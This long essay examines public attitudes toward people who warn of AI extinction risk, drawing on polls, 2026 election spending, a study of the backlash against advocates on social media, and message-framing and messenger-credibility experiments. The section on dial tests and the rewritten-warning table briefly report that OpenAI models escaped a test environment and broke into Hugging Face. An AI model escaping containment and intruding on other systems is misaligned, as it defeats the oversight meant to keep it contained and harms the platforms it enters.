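Each question in the table is easier to say yes to than the one above it, so the steep rise in these figures may not show that belief in the danger grew. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance could consistently call it unlikely, describe the risk as moderate and be very concerned about it. SmarterArticles, however, writes that belief in the danger "rose on cue" after the September warnings.

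Comparing answers to a repeated question is safer. In September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and that figure had hardly changed since March. If many people had reacted to Coxon by warming to AI, the figure should have fallen. But a question about daily life could miss a change in how people think about extinction, and it can't show a change in how they think about Coxon.

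Most people wanted AI companies to slow down. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. It also found that 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want development to slow but not stop. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most of the public therefore agrees with advocates who ask for a slower pace, but may not agree with those who want a permanent ban.

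### Whether people trust those who warn

No published poll seems to have asked whether people like AI risk advocates. The closest questions are about AI executives, some of whom issue warnings while building the technology. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% trusted them a lot. SmarterArticles reports that about half of respondents in the POLITICO poll thought the AI leaders who give warnings genuinely believe them.

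Both results can be true because a person can believe that Dario Amodei is sincerely afraid and still not trust him to put safety before profit. Distrust of executives also doesn't seem to stop people from worrying. 74% distrusted company leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. Many of them may worry partly because they distrust the executives.

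This fits the prediction that the public would be suspicious of people who profit from AI. It is much weaker evidence of how the public sees Coxon, who had given up his job, or campaigners who never worked at an AI company. Devlin writes that a feeling of powerlessness is feeding resentment towards big technology companies. People who are angry with those companies may see a defector as an ally.

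Belief in the danger has led to little public action. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in February 2026, and the organisers called it the largest protest on AI safety up to then. SmarterArticles contrasts this turnout with the majorities in polls, and adds that AI wasn't among the 16 national worries that Gallup measured in March. The Gallup list is weak evidence because Gallup chose the topics, so respondents had no chance to say AI worried them. The small march fits the idea that people can agree with activists without wanting to join them, but most people never march for anything, and many may not have heard about this march.

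### What the midterm elections showed

Voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026 had an easier way to act. Both sides of the argument over AI regulation had set up super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By October the group was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter.

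The industry's groups did badly on election night and the safety groups did well. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer). Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups critical of the industry, had set out to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*).

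This is poor evidence of what voters think about AI, because Democrats won almost everywhere. In many of these places, a Republican backed by Leading the Future would probably have lost even without its support. Hashim himself concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

Two polls on how much AI mattered to voters asked different questions and got very different results. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *Was this the AI election?* that when a New York Times/Siena poll let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres mattered most to their vote. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call many issues major, and she is more likely to mention AI if the pollster brings it up.

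The clearest votes were on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them went against the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also describes an electorate angry mainly about data centres. But people can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, so their votes don't show that they liked anyone who warns of extinction.

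Alex Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill as a member of the New York State Assembly, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future and the safety network Public First (apparently unconnected with the pollster of that name) together spent $50.7 million in that year's primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. With so much money spent on the race, his defeat is weak evidence that voters dislike people who warn about AI. Bores said the spending had at least drawn attention to the issue.

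The elections make it less plausible that the public widely resented AI safety campaigners. If it had, the campaigners' support should have hurt candidates, and opponents would have had strong reason to point it out. Candidates with such support did well, although a modest disadvantage might have gone unnoticed in a Democratic landslide.

### The attacks of September 2026

People who warned about AI met a burst of hostility on X in September. Tyler Johnston, an AI safety advocate, studied it in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack.

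Johnston looked at nine claims that had been around for some time and found that each spiked straight after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, which came out four days later. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others were criticisms of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or arguments that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary.

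According to Johnston, a web of accounts with ties to the industry and the White House posted or amplified much of the criticism. They included the accounts of Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and two other groups opposed to regulation, Alliance for the Future and Innovation Council Action. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) later reported that Innovation Council Action's directors include executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, who co-hosts *All-In* and has advised President Trump on AI. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

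Johnston's study is good evidence that powerful people with an interest in avoiding regulation joined the backlash, but weaker evidence that they caused it. He searched for particular attacks and studied the accounts that made them, so he can't say how common such attacks were among everyone who discussed Coxon. He also found hostile accounts with no known ties to the industry, including those of Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and a few critics on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

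The spike is also hard to interpret without knowing how many posts there were in total. As an invented example, suppose people write 10,000 posts about AI safety in a normal week and 500 are hostile. After Coxon resigns, the total jumps to 100,000 and 5,000 are hostile. Attacks have increased tenfold, but the hostile share is still 5%. To show that opinion had turned against advocates, Johnston would have needed to count friendly and neutral posts too.

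Accounts that attack at the same time may be following a plan, or their owners may all have read the same news. Johnston also counts the argument about liability laws as an attack, but whether existing law gives companies enough reason to be careful is an ordinary policy question, and someone who makes the argument may have nothing against Coxon.

### Hostility as a political tactic

An organisation that opposes regulation has a reason to attack advocates even if no one there dislikes them. A consultant who writes "doomer cult" may feel nothing about Coxon. In that case, the psychological research does little to explain why he wrote the post, but it may help explain why he expected it to work.

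The attacks match the mechanisms behind resentment fairly well. A reader who believes that campaigners secretly serve OpenAI and Anthropic has reason to suspect their motives. The label "cult" gives her an unflattering stereotype, and "woke" marks the warning, for a conservative reader, as coming from the other side. The accusations don't need to be consistent. Johnston found that advocates were accused both of promoting a left-wing or globalist agenda and of entrenching the power of two large companies.

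Such attacks could turn a broad worry into a partisan one. In a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The attacks may have contributed to that gap, but so may Trump's own statements, Bernie Sanders's campaign for a ban, or older differences over regulating business. An earlier poll with the same question would show whether the gap had grown, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

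Trump also gave a reason for his position when he was asked on 11 September whether extinction worried him. He said it didn't, and that he was worried about what would happen if America didn't "win AI". Someone can sincerely think that falling behind China is the greater danger and oppose Coxon's proposals for that reason, without disliking him. But calling the fear of extinction a hoax suggests that the people who express it are deceiving the public.

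Critics reply that the safety side has plenty of money too. Johnston concedes this, and the election figures support it. According to Gage, safety and populist super PACs had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's side. These totals leave out some of the industry's money. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

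The reply fairly answers anyone who presents advocates as amateurs up against a rich industry, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong or insincere. A donor who fears extinction will pay for campaigns about it, just as an investor who expects AI to bring abundance will pay to stop regulation, so any distrust based on self-interest should apply to both.

### People who think the warnings are wrong

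Many critics of the warnings have reasons unrelated to resentment or a campaign. Pinker expressed scepticism about AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* in 2018, eight years before Coxon resigned, so his view can't be a reaction to the resignation.

Pinker can evidently find a forecast ridiculous without despising the person who makes it. In his 2026 essay he ridicules *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The essay's first heading is "Really? Really?" Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and that the scenario's authors had considered 2027 the most likely year for the key developments, though their median estimates were later. Yet he calls Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire". When Alexander challenged him to a public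 debate with money at stake, Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and published an open letter to Alexander.

Other critics object to the priorities. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that *Terminator* scenarios distract from real issues, SmarterArticles reports. The technology critic Paris Marx goes further and calls apocalypse talk a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products, a charge close to Philip Ball's. Wachter's objection doesn't depend on whether advocates are sincere, while Marx's partly questions their motives. Both could be right that present harms deserve more attention, whatever the chance of extinction.

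Some people who complain about "doom" don't oppose the advocates. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin objects to the feeling that nobody can resist the spread of AI, and she urges readers to use their power as consumers and citizens. She doesn't dispute the extinction warnings, but a keyword search for hostile uses of "doom" could easily include her article by mistake.

### Disbelief instead of dislike

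The blogger Alex Wennerberg thinks the main problem is that people can't believe the advocates mean what they say. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), he describes how the audience at a book talk by Marx laughed when he asked why extinction campaigners and data-centre protesters have so little to do with each other. He thinks few people outside a small community take the extinction warnings very seriously.

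Wennerberg blames the tone. He says Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction read like "a fun little factoid". Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would disrupt normal life within a year, possibly by killing or enslaving people, but he did so in a long, carefully qualified post. Wennerberg says he would be out of his mind if he believed such things. When researchers discuss the end of the world calmly and then go back to work at an AI company, an ordinary listener may conclude that they don't really believe it.

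Calm people can be sincere. A surgeon who calmly discusses a patient's chance of dying isn't indifferent to it, and researchers who have worried about AI for years have had time to get used to the idea. Wennerberg accepts that they mean what they say. He is writing about how they come across, and his evidence is his own reaction and the laughter of one audience at an event for a left-wing critic of technology.

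The polls only partly support him. In them, about half of Americans think AI leaders believe their own warnings, and most people don't dismiss the danger when asked about it. But telling a pollster that extinction is a moderate risk takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything, so the same person might still laugh at a stranger who raises it over dinner.

Wennerberg finds the Stop AI protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates more believable than the researchers, because nobody could accuse them of being insincere. Research on other movements suggests that the same behaviour makes protesters less popular, so if Wennerberg is right, advocates may have to choose between credibility and popularity.

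### How much of the hostility is resentment

Nobody has measured how much of the hostility comes from resentment, political interest or plain disagreement, and a single post can contain all three. As a rough judgement from the evidence, though, little of the general public's reaction looks like resentment of advocates. Most people share the worry in some form, want companies to slow down and direct their distrust at executives. The research on onlookers would predict this, but it would also be true if most people had never thought about the advocates.

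The September attacks look more political than psychological, at least among the accounts with the greatest reach. Many of the people running those accounts had a stake in avoiding regulation, and they attacked Coxon with arguments they had already been using. Disagreement better explains the critics who write at length. Pinker and Wachter give reasons that a reader can check, and Pinker held his view long before the resignation.

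Resentment is most likely among people whom these sources barely cover, such as heavy users of AI who feel that a campaigner is blaming them. A researcher could look for it in Johnston's collection by separating posts that insult advocates from posts that dispute a claim or a policy, then excluding accounts with industry ties and accounts that had attacked AI safety before 8 September. The remaining insults would be the best candidates for resentment. The researcher could then ask the people who posted them how often they use AI, and whether they think Coxon looks down on them for it.

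## Which ways of putting the warning reduce backlash

Advocates can control a warning's framing, meaning which harm, reason or value it puts first, but not whether their listeners work at AI companies or already dislike activists. Several groups have tested framings of AI risk since late 2025. Nearly all measured whether a message made people more worried, more willing to act or more supportive of regulation, but hardly any asked what people thought of the messenger.

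A message can recruit some people and annoy the rest. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to measure intentions to act and real steps such as signing a petition. If a quarter of readers sign, the petition has done well, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many of the others now find the campaigner irritating.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people how much they liked the names of causes, but not how much they liked speakers. According to a summary posted under *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, people liked "longtermism" (the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority) less than the other terms, and liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well.

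### Which harm to mention first

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

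Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the messages clearly but doesn't show how persuasive each one is. People have to pick a best and a worst message in every question, even if they would sign a petition on all six themes or on none, so extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One line about AI being a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" scored badly enough to lower the average for mental health. Without it, people picked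 the remaining mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a stronger test, which randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks (2026) report in *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* that, of the 11 arguments tested, environmental damage made people most willing to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives scores from the trial's index: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

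The two tests disagree about jobs partly because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include the environment among their six themes. They also surveyed a different country and asked people to predict their own behaviour. Extinction came last in both tests, which is more convincing than either result alone, particularly since Trippenbach and colleagues think the danger is real and presumably hoped people would respond to it.

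Social Change Lab's environmental result has some independent support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in a preregistered online experiment that negative messages about AI's environmental effects raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. But the lab's funders in the year before the trial included the Climate Emergency Fund, which has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration and random assignment limit how much this funding could have influenced the result. The ranking may also change with the news. Child safety came up much more in participants' written answers during a scandal over people using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make fake nude images.

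In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. That gives campaigners who want signatures a reason to make people angry, but the target of the anger matters if they also want to avoid resentment. "This company wants your town's water" directs the anger at a company. "Every question you ask a chatbot wastes water" is about the same harm but blames the listener. The trial didn't compare these messages, so the high score for the environment doesn't mean that every environmental message is safe from backlash.

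### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction warnings fail: people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who think about their own death cling harder to their existing views. In 2022, a large project called Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of that theory's best-known results. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI.

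If reminders of death made people reject the message, reading about catastrophe should leave their opinions unchanged or turn them against it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

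These readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A large Bayes factor means that a change almost certainly happened, but it is much weaker evidence of how big the change was.

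The result on safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered one set of questions about it before reading and a different set afterwards, always in the same order. If the second set tended to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence in testing would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so it avoids this problem. The evidence was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, a concern central to most extinction warnings.

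The packet also had little or no effect on how much people blamed developers for harm. But the questions concerned cases such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, so this result may not reassure engineers who worry that such articles turn readers against them. None of the questions were about the people who wrote the warnings.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI that either used or avoided human terms such as "think". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) advises communicators to separate AI from human intelligence to reduce fatalism and fear. That may be good advice for other reasons, but Hou and colleagues' results suggest that changing a few words has little effect in one sitting.

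A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 gave people more time with the argument. Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

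Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

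Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

People who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical, and an audience that starts at 50% is already far more worried than most. Without a control group, we also can't separate the effect of the argument from the pressure of answering the same question twice within about an hour, just after a speaker has made clear what he thinks the answer is. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who disliked him enough to walk out.

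These two studies make it unlikely that most people shut out talk of extinction. People who spend half an hour or more with the argument seem to become more worried. But they may not sign anything, and the British trial suggests that they are less likely to sign than people who have read about data centres. So an advocate who wants to inform an audience could reasonably choose a different opening from one who wants to collect signatures.

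Politicians may respond differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public campaigns, but it also reports that a three-person team at ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

Critics such as Sandra Wachter object that extinction stories distract people from harms that AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises their finding that the stories made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry, so an advocate who mentions extinction to someone worried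 about her job probably won't make her less worried about it. But experiments on readers can't measure whether extinction stories take newspaper space and parliamentary time away from immediate harms.

### Telling people what has already happened

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe and regulation. The research firm ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about what they were hearing. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups.

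In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, more had come out about how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story and reports a sizable effect. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

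The two scripts differed in both speaker and evidence, so the second may have persuaded people better because it described an event rather than a prediction, or only because conservatives were no longer hearing from executives they distrusted. The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have reduced resistance from people who were about to make that objection. Engagious gives no group sizes, and focus groups are usually small, so some of the difference may come from who happened to take part.

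Vividness may matter as much as truth. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier test of several stories about AI risk, most of them from news reports. The most compelling was an invented story in which a nerve agent designed by AI killed an identifiable person. The Hugging Face story may therefore have worked because people could picture it. Real events have a further advantage, because sceptical listeners can check them without having to trust the advocate.

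Engagious also dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber and replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing," which did much better. The first claim had done poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, although they worried about AI's effect on children. This fits the idea that people resist messages that insult them, but they may also have rejected the first claim because they thought it was false.

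In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Advocates who only want support for a testing law may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill them.

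### Duties, consequences and political values

A vegan can appeal to duty, by saying that killing animals is wrong, or to results, by saying that eating less meat reduces suffering. The first reason implies that anyone who eats meat is breaking a duty, while a listener can agree with the second without having broken one. Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019), in *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, found that people expected more moral reproach from a vegan who gave the duty-based reason, and rated that vegan lower. They presented the study as a conference poster, and the abstract gives neither a sample size nor effect sizes, so the result is tentative. Unlike the AI tests, though, the study measured what people thought of the speaker.

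If the result holds for AI, "training this model now makes a catastrophe more likely" would probably provoke less backlash than "it is wrong to train this model", because an engineer can dispute the first as a forecast without being accused of doing wrong. But Montealegre and colleagues found that people think less of donors who calculate how to do the most good, so an advocate who talks only of consequences may seem less accusing but colder. Self-interested reasons imply even less reproach, as the money-saving Tim showed, but few advocates could honestly give one.

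Listeners may also reject an argument because they associate it with the other political side. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have studied moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from values the listener already holds. In a 2013 paper, they reported that conservatives supported environmental protection nearly as much as liberals did when a message described pollution as contaminating something pure. Environmental campaigners more often talk about harm and care, which appeal more to liberals.

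Nobody seems to have published a test of moral reframing on AI warnings, but the message tests offer some hints. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. But these results are about which threats people fear, whereas moral reframing keeps the threat the same and changes the value the argument appeals to. A reframed warning might tell a liberal that a few rich companies are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it, and a conservative that unelected executives are making decisions that belong to families and to the nation.

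Talking about national security can also backfire. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that if America regulated its own companies, nothing would hold China back. A campaigner who wins their attention by mentioning China may strengthen their case for racing. Most of these men favoured a binding international agreement, so she would need to mention that at the same time. She should also assume that each side will see the message meant for the other. A liberal who discovers that she praises the nation to one audience and fairness to another may reasonably wonder whether she believes in either.

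### Blaming the system

An advocate can also try to avoid accusing anyone. The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to present AI's problems as systemic and to say that public action can solve them. It also advises them to draw attention to the people who design, train and use AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) says this helps the public see how people can influence AI instead of merely being subject to it.

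These two pieces of advice are compatible for most of the public, but they conflict for an engineer who helps train AI. When a retired teacher hears "People chose to build it this way," she gains hope that people can choose differently, but the engineer hears that she is one of the people who made that choice.

*Gambling products are designed to be addictive* (2026) tested messages that criticise the gambling industry, and the one in its title drew the most positive written responses. Gamblers can hear that message without feeling accused, since it blames the product. It didn't suit everyone, though, because many participants saw gambling as a matter of personal responsibility. A similar message about chatbots might spare heavy users, but the people who design chatbots would feel it was about them.

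To avoid blaming engineers, an advocate would have to blame competition between companies or the lack of any law. Coxon partly did this when he wrote about the pressure to race. But people can use the same explanation to excuse themselves. If an advocate wants engineers to refuse certain work, blaming the race can backfire, because an engineer may conclude that her own decisions make no difference.

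### A warning to engineers, rewritten

In the following invented warning, someone who has just resigned from an AI company writes to the engineers who stayed. The middle column lists the reactions each sentence might provoke, based on the research on vegetarians, moral rebels, hypocrites and bad news.

| Original | What it may provoke | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| I resigned because what we do here is wrong. | Feeling accused, since a duty applies to everyone who stayed | I resigned because I think training more powerful models before anyone can control them makes a catastrophe more likely. |
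| You know it too, but you keep quiet for the money. | Feeling accused, and anger at what may be a false charge | Some of you stay because you think someone less careful would take your place, and you may be right. |
| I gave up a fortune so that I could tell the truth. | Suspicion of his motives, and competition for a good name | I gave up some shares by leaving, and I still own shares in another AI company. |
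| Superintelligence will kill everyone, your children included. | Disbelief, or dislike of whoever brings bad news | This summer OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. I think there is a one in five chance that a far more capable system will kill everyone, and we can still prevent it. |
| If you have a conscience, quit. | Self-involvement, because everyone who stays has now refused | If you share this worry, please sign the letter asking for a slower pace, whether you stay or go. |

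Nobody has tested either version, and the middle column is guesswork from experiments on other people.

The second sentence probably matters most, because it replaces an accusation with the reason many engineers give for staying. It is also the riskiest change, because a reader who was uneasy about her job may feel relieved to hear a critic say she could be right. In Cramwinckel and colleagues' experiments, people who admired a refuser thought less of themselves. If that discomfort leads some engineers to speak up, a warning that removes it will make the critic more popular but bring about less change.

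The last sentence asks for something smaller, which many more people can agree to. But the grocery study suggests that an engineer who refuses even that may find the author more irritating than if the author had asked for nothing. Rösler and colleagues' results on stating good intentions suggest that adding a line such as "I'm writing because I want to help" would do little to reduce backlash.

Comparing the two complete versions would show whether the rewrite works, but not which change caused the effect. Mixing old and new sentences at random would show both. Five sentences with two versions each give 32 possible posts. If 500 engineers each read one post, about 250 would see the old version of any given sentence and 250 the new one, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.25. They would need to say separately how much they like the author, whether they believe him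 and whether they will sign, because the second sentence of the post could easily make them like him more but make them less willing to sign.

### What softening can cost

A softer warning is honest only if its author believes it. The rewrite changes "will kill everyone" to "a one in five chance". If the author thinks the chance is one in five, this corrects an exaggeration. But if he thinks it is nine in ten, he has told his former colleagues something false in order to be liked. Saying "you may be right" is likewise honest only if he believes it.

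An advocate who worries most about extinction but leads with water use, because it tested better, may mislead people about her motives without saying anything false. Jordan and colleagues' work on hypocrisy suggests that people resent such false impressions when they discover them. Some critics have already noticed that campaigners test their messages. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacks organisations for "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", and cites a large British study in which messages about extinction failed and those about the environment did better. Companies test their advertising in the same way, but a campaigner who claims to be telling people an urgent truth has more to lose if she seems to have chosen it because it tested well. She can avoid most of this problem by naming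 her main worry, even if she doesn't start with it.

Someone who campaigns on anger about chatbots and suicide may also win policies that do little to prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this anger will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could help against catastrophe too, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits and content warnings. Parents who joined the campaign to protect children would then have no particular reason to stay once chatbots are safe for children.

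Making a warning gentler can also make it less urgent. Ganga Shreedhar and her colleagues asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, and people chose gentle, polite ones. But when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. The AI tests in which people judged for themselves what would move them may therefore be misleading. The result also suggests that campaigners who write only what readers say they like will recruit fewer of them. However, the researchers measured engagement, which doesn't capture the annoyance of people who scrolled past. They also tested messages about floods on the general public, so the result may not apply to warnings to engineers about their jobs.

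A warning can also be too urgent. In Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions*, people who felt fear about the climate supported climate policies more, while people who felt dread, which the researchers describe as overwhelming fear combined with a sense that the outcome is inevitable, supported them less. The study found only a correlation, so people may have felt more dread because they already thought the policies were useless. If dread does weaken support, "we can still prevent it" is the most useful part of the rewritten warning, but an advocate who thinks it is too late can't honestly say it.

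## Which messengers meet less backlash

People can react differently to the same warning depending on who delivers it, which psychologists call a messenger effect. Part of this effect may come from how the advocate lives. An advocate who ignores his own advice looks like a hypocrite, but one who follows it perfectly may make his listeners feel ashamed. Climate researchers have tested both dangers, and hypocrisy seems to be much the bigger one.

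### The researcher with the big house

In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked about 3,000 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised the audience to use less energy. In some versions the researcher flew to conferences all over the world, and in others the researcher owned a large house that used a lot of energy. Participants minded the house more than the flights, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Buying carbon offsets improved the researcher's standing but didn't fully repair it. Flying adds much more to a climate researcher's carbon footprint than home energy does, according to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, but people may have excused it as part of the job.

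In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) then tested whether a messenger's large carbon footprint also reduces support for the policies he recommends. They had 3,646 Americans read about a researcher who gave similar advice and also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked about his own home, he described either a modest one with green electricity or a large one with a high energy bill. His credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one, on a scale from −1 to +1. Support for his policy was also lower with the large home, but only by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six policies, the drop was not statistically significant.

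The credibility scale probably exaggerates the damage. One of its six items measures whether participants think the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, which the experimenters had made true of one researcher and false of the other. If only the answers to that item had differed, by the full length of the scale, the gap would have been 0.33, three quarters of the gap they found. The policy question doesn't have this problem, so its 0.2-point difference is a better guide to how much an advocate's hypocrisy harms his cause.

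An advocate can also regain credibility. In another experiment by Attari and colleagues, with 1,772 participants, some people read that the researcher used to waste energy but had changed his ways. They found him about as credible as earlier participants had found a researcher with a small footprint, so they seemed to judge him by how he lived now. It made little difference whether he had moved to a smaller house with solar panels or had only changed his light bulbs and thermostat settings.

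### The neighbour who never flies

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, compared an advocate who falls short with one who does everything right. They analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who had read about Katherine Branner, described as either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour they met on the way home. She recommended an optional programme that supplies homes with renewable electricity for about 10% more, and she mentioned her own habits.

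In the worst version, Branner's home was among the least efficient 5%, she ate a lot of meat and she hadn't joined the programme herself. In the middle version she had joined, had cut down on meat and avoided flying when she could. In the exemplary version she had joined, her home was in the most efficient 1%, she ate no meat or cheese and she never flew.

| Branner's habits | Credibility as a scientist | Credibility as a neighbour | Interest when a scientist asked | Interest when a neighbour asked |
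|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
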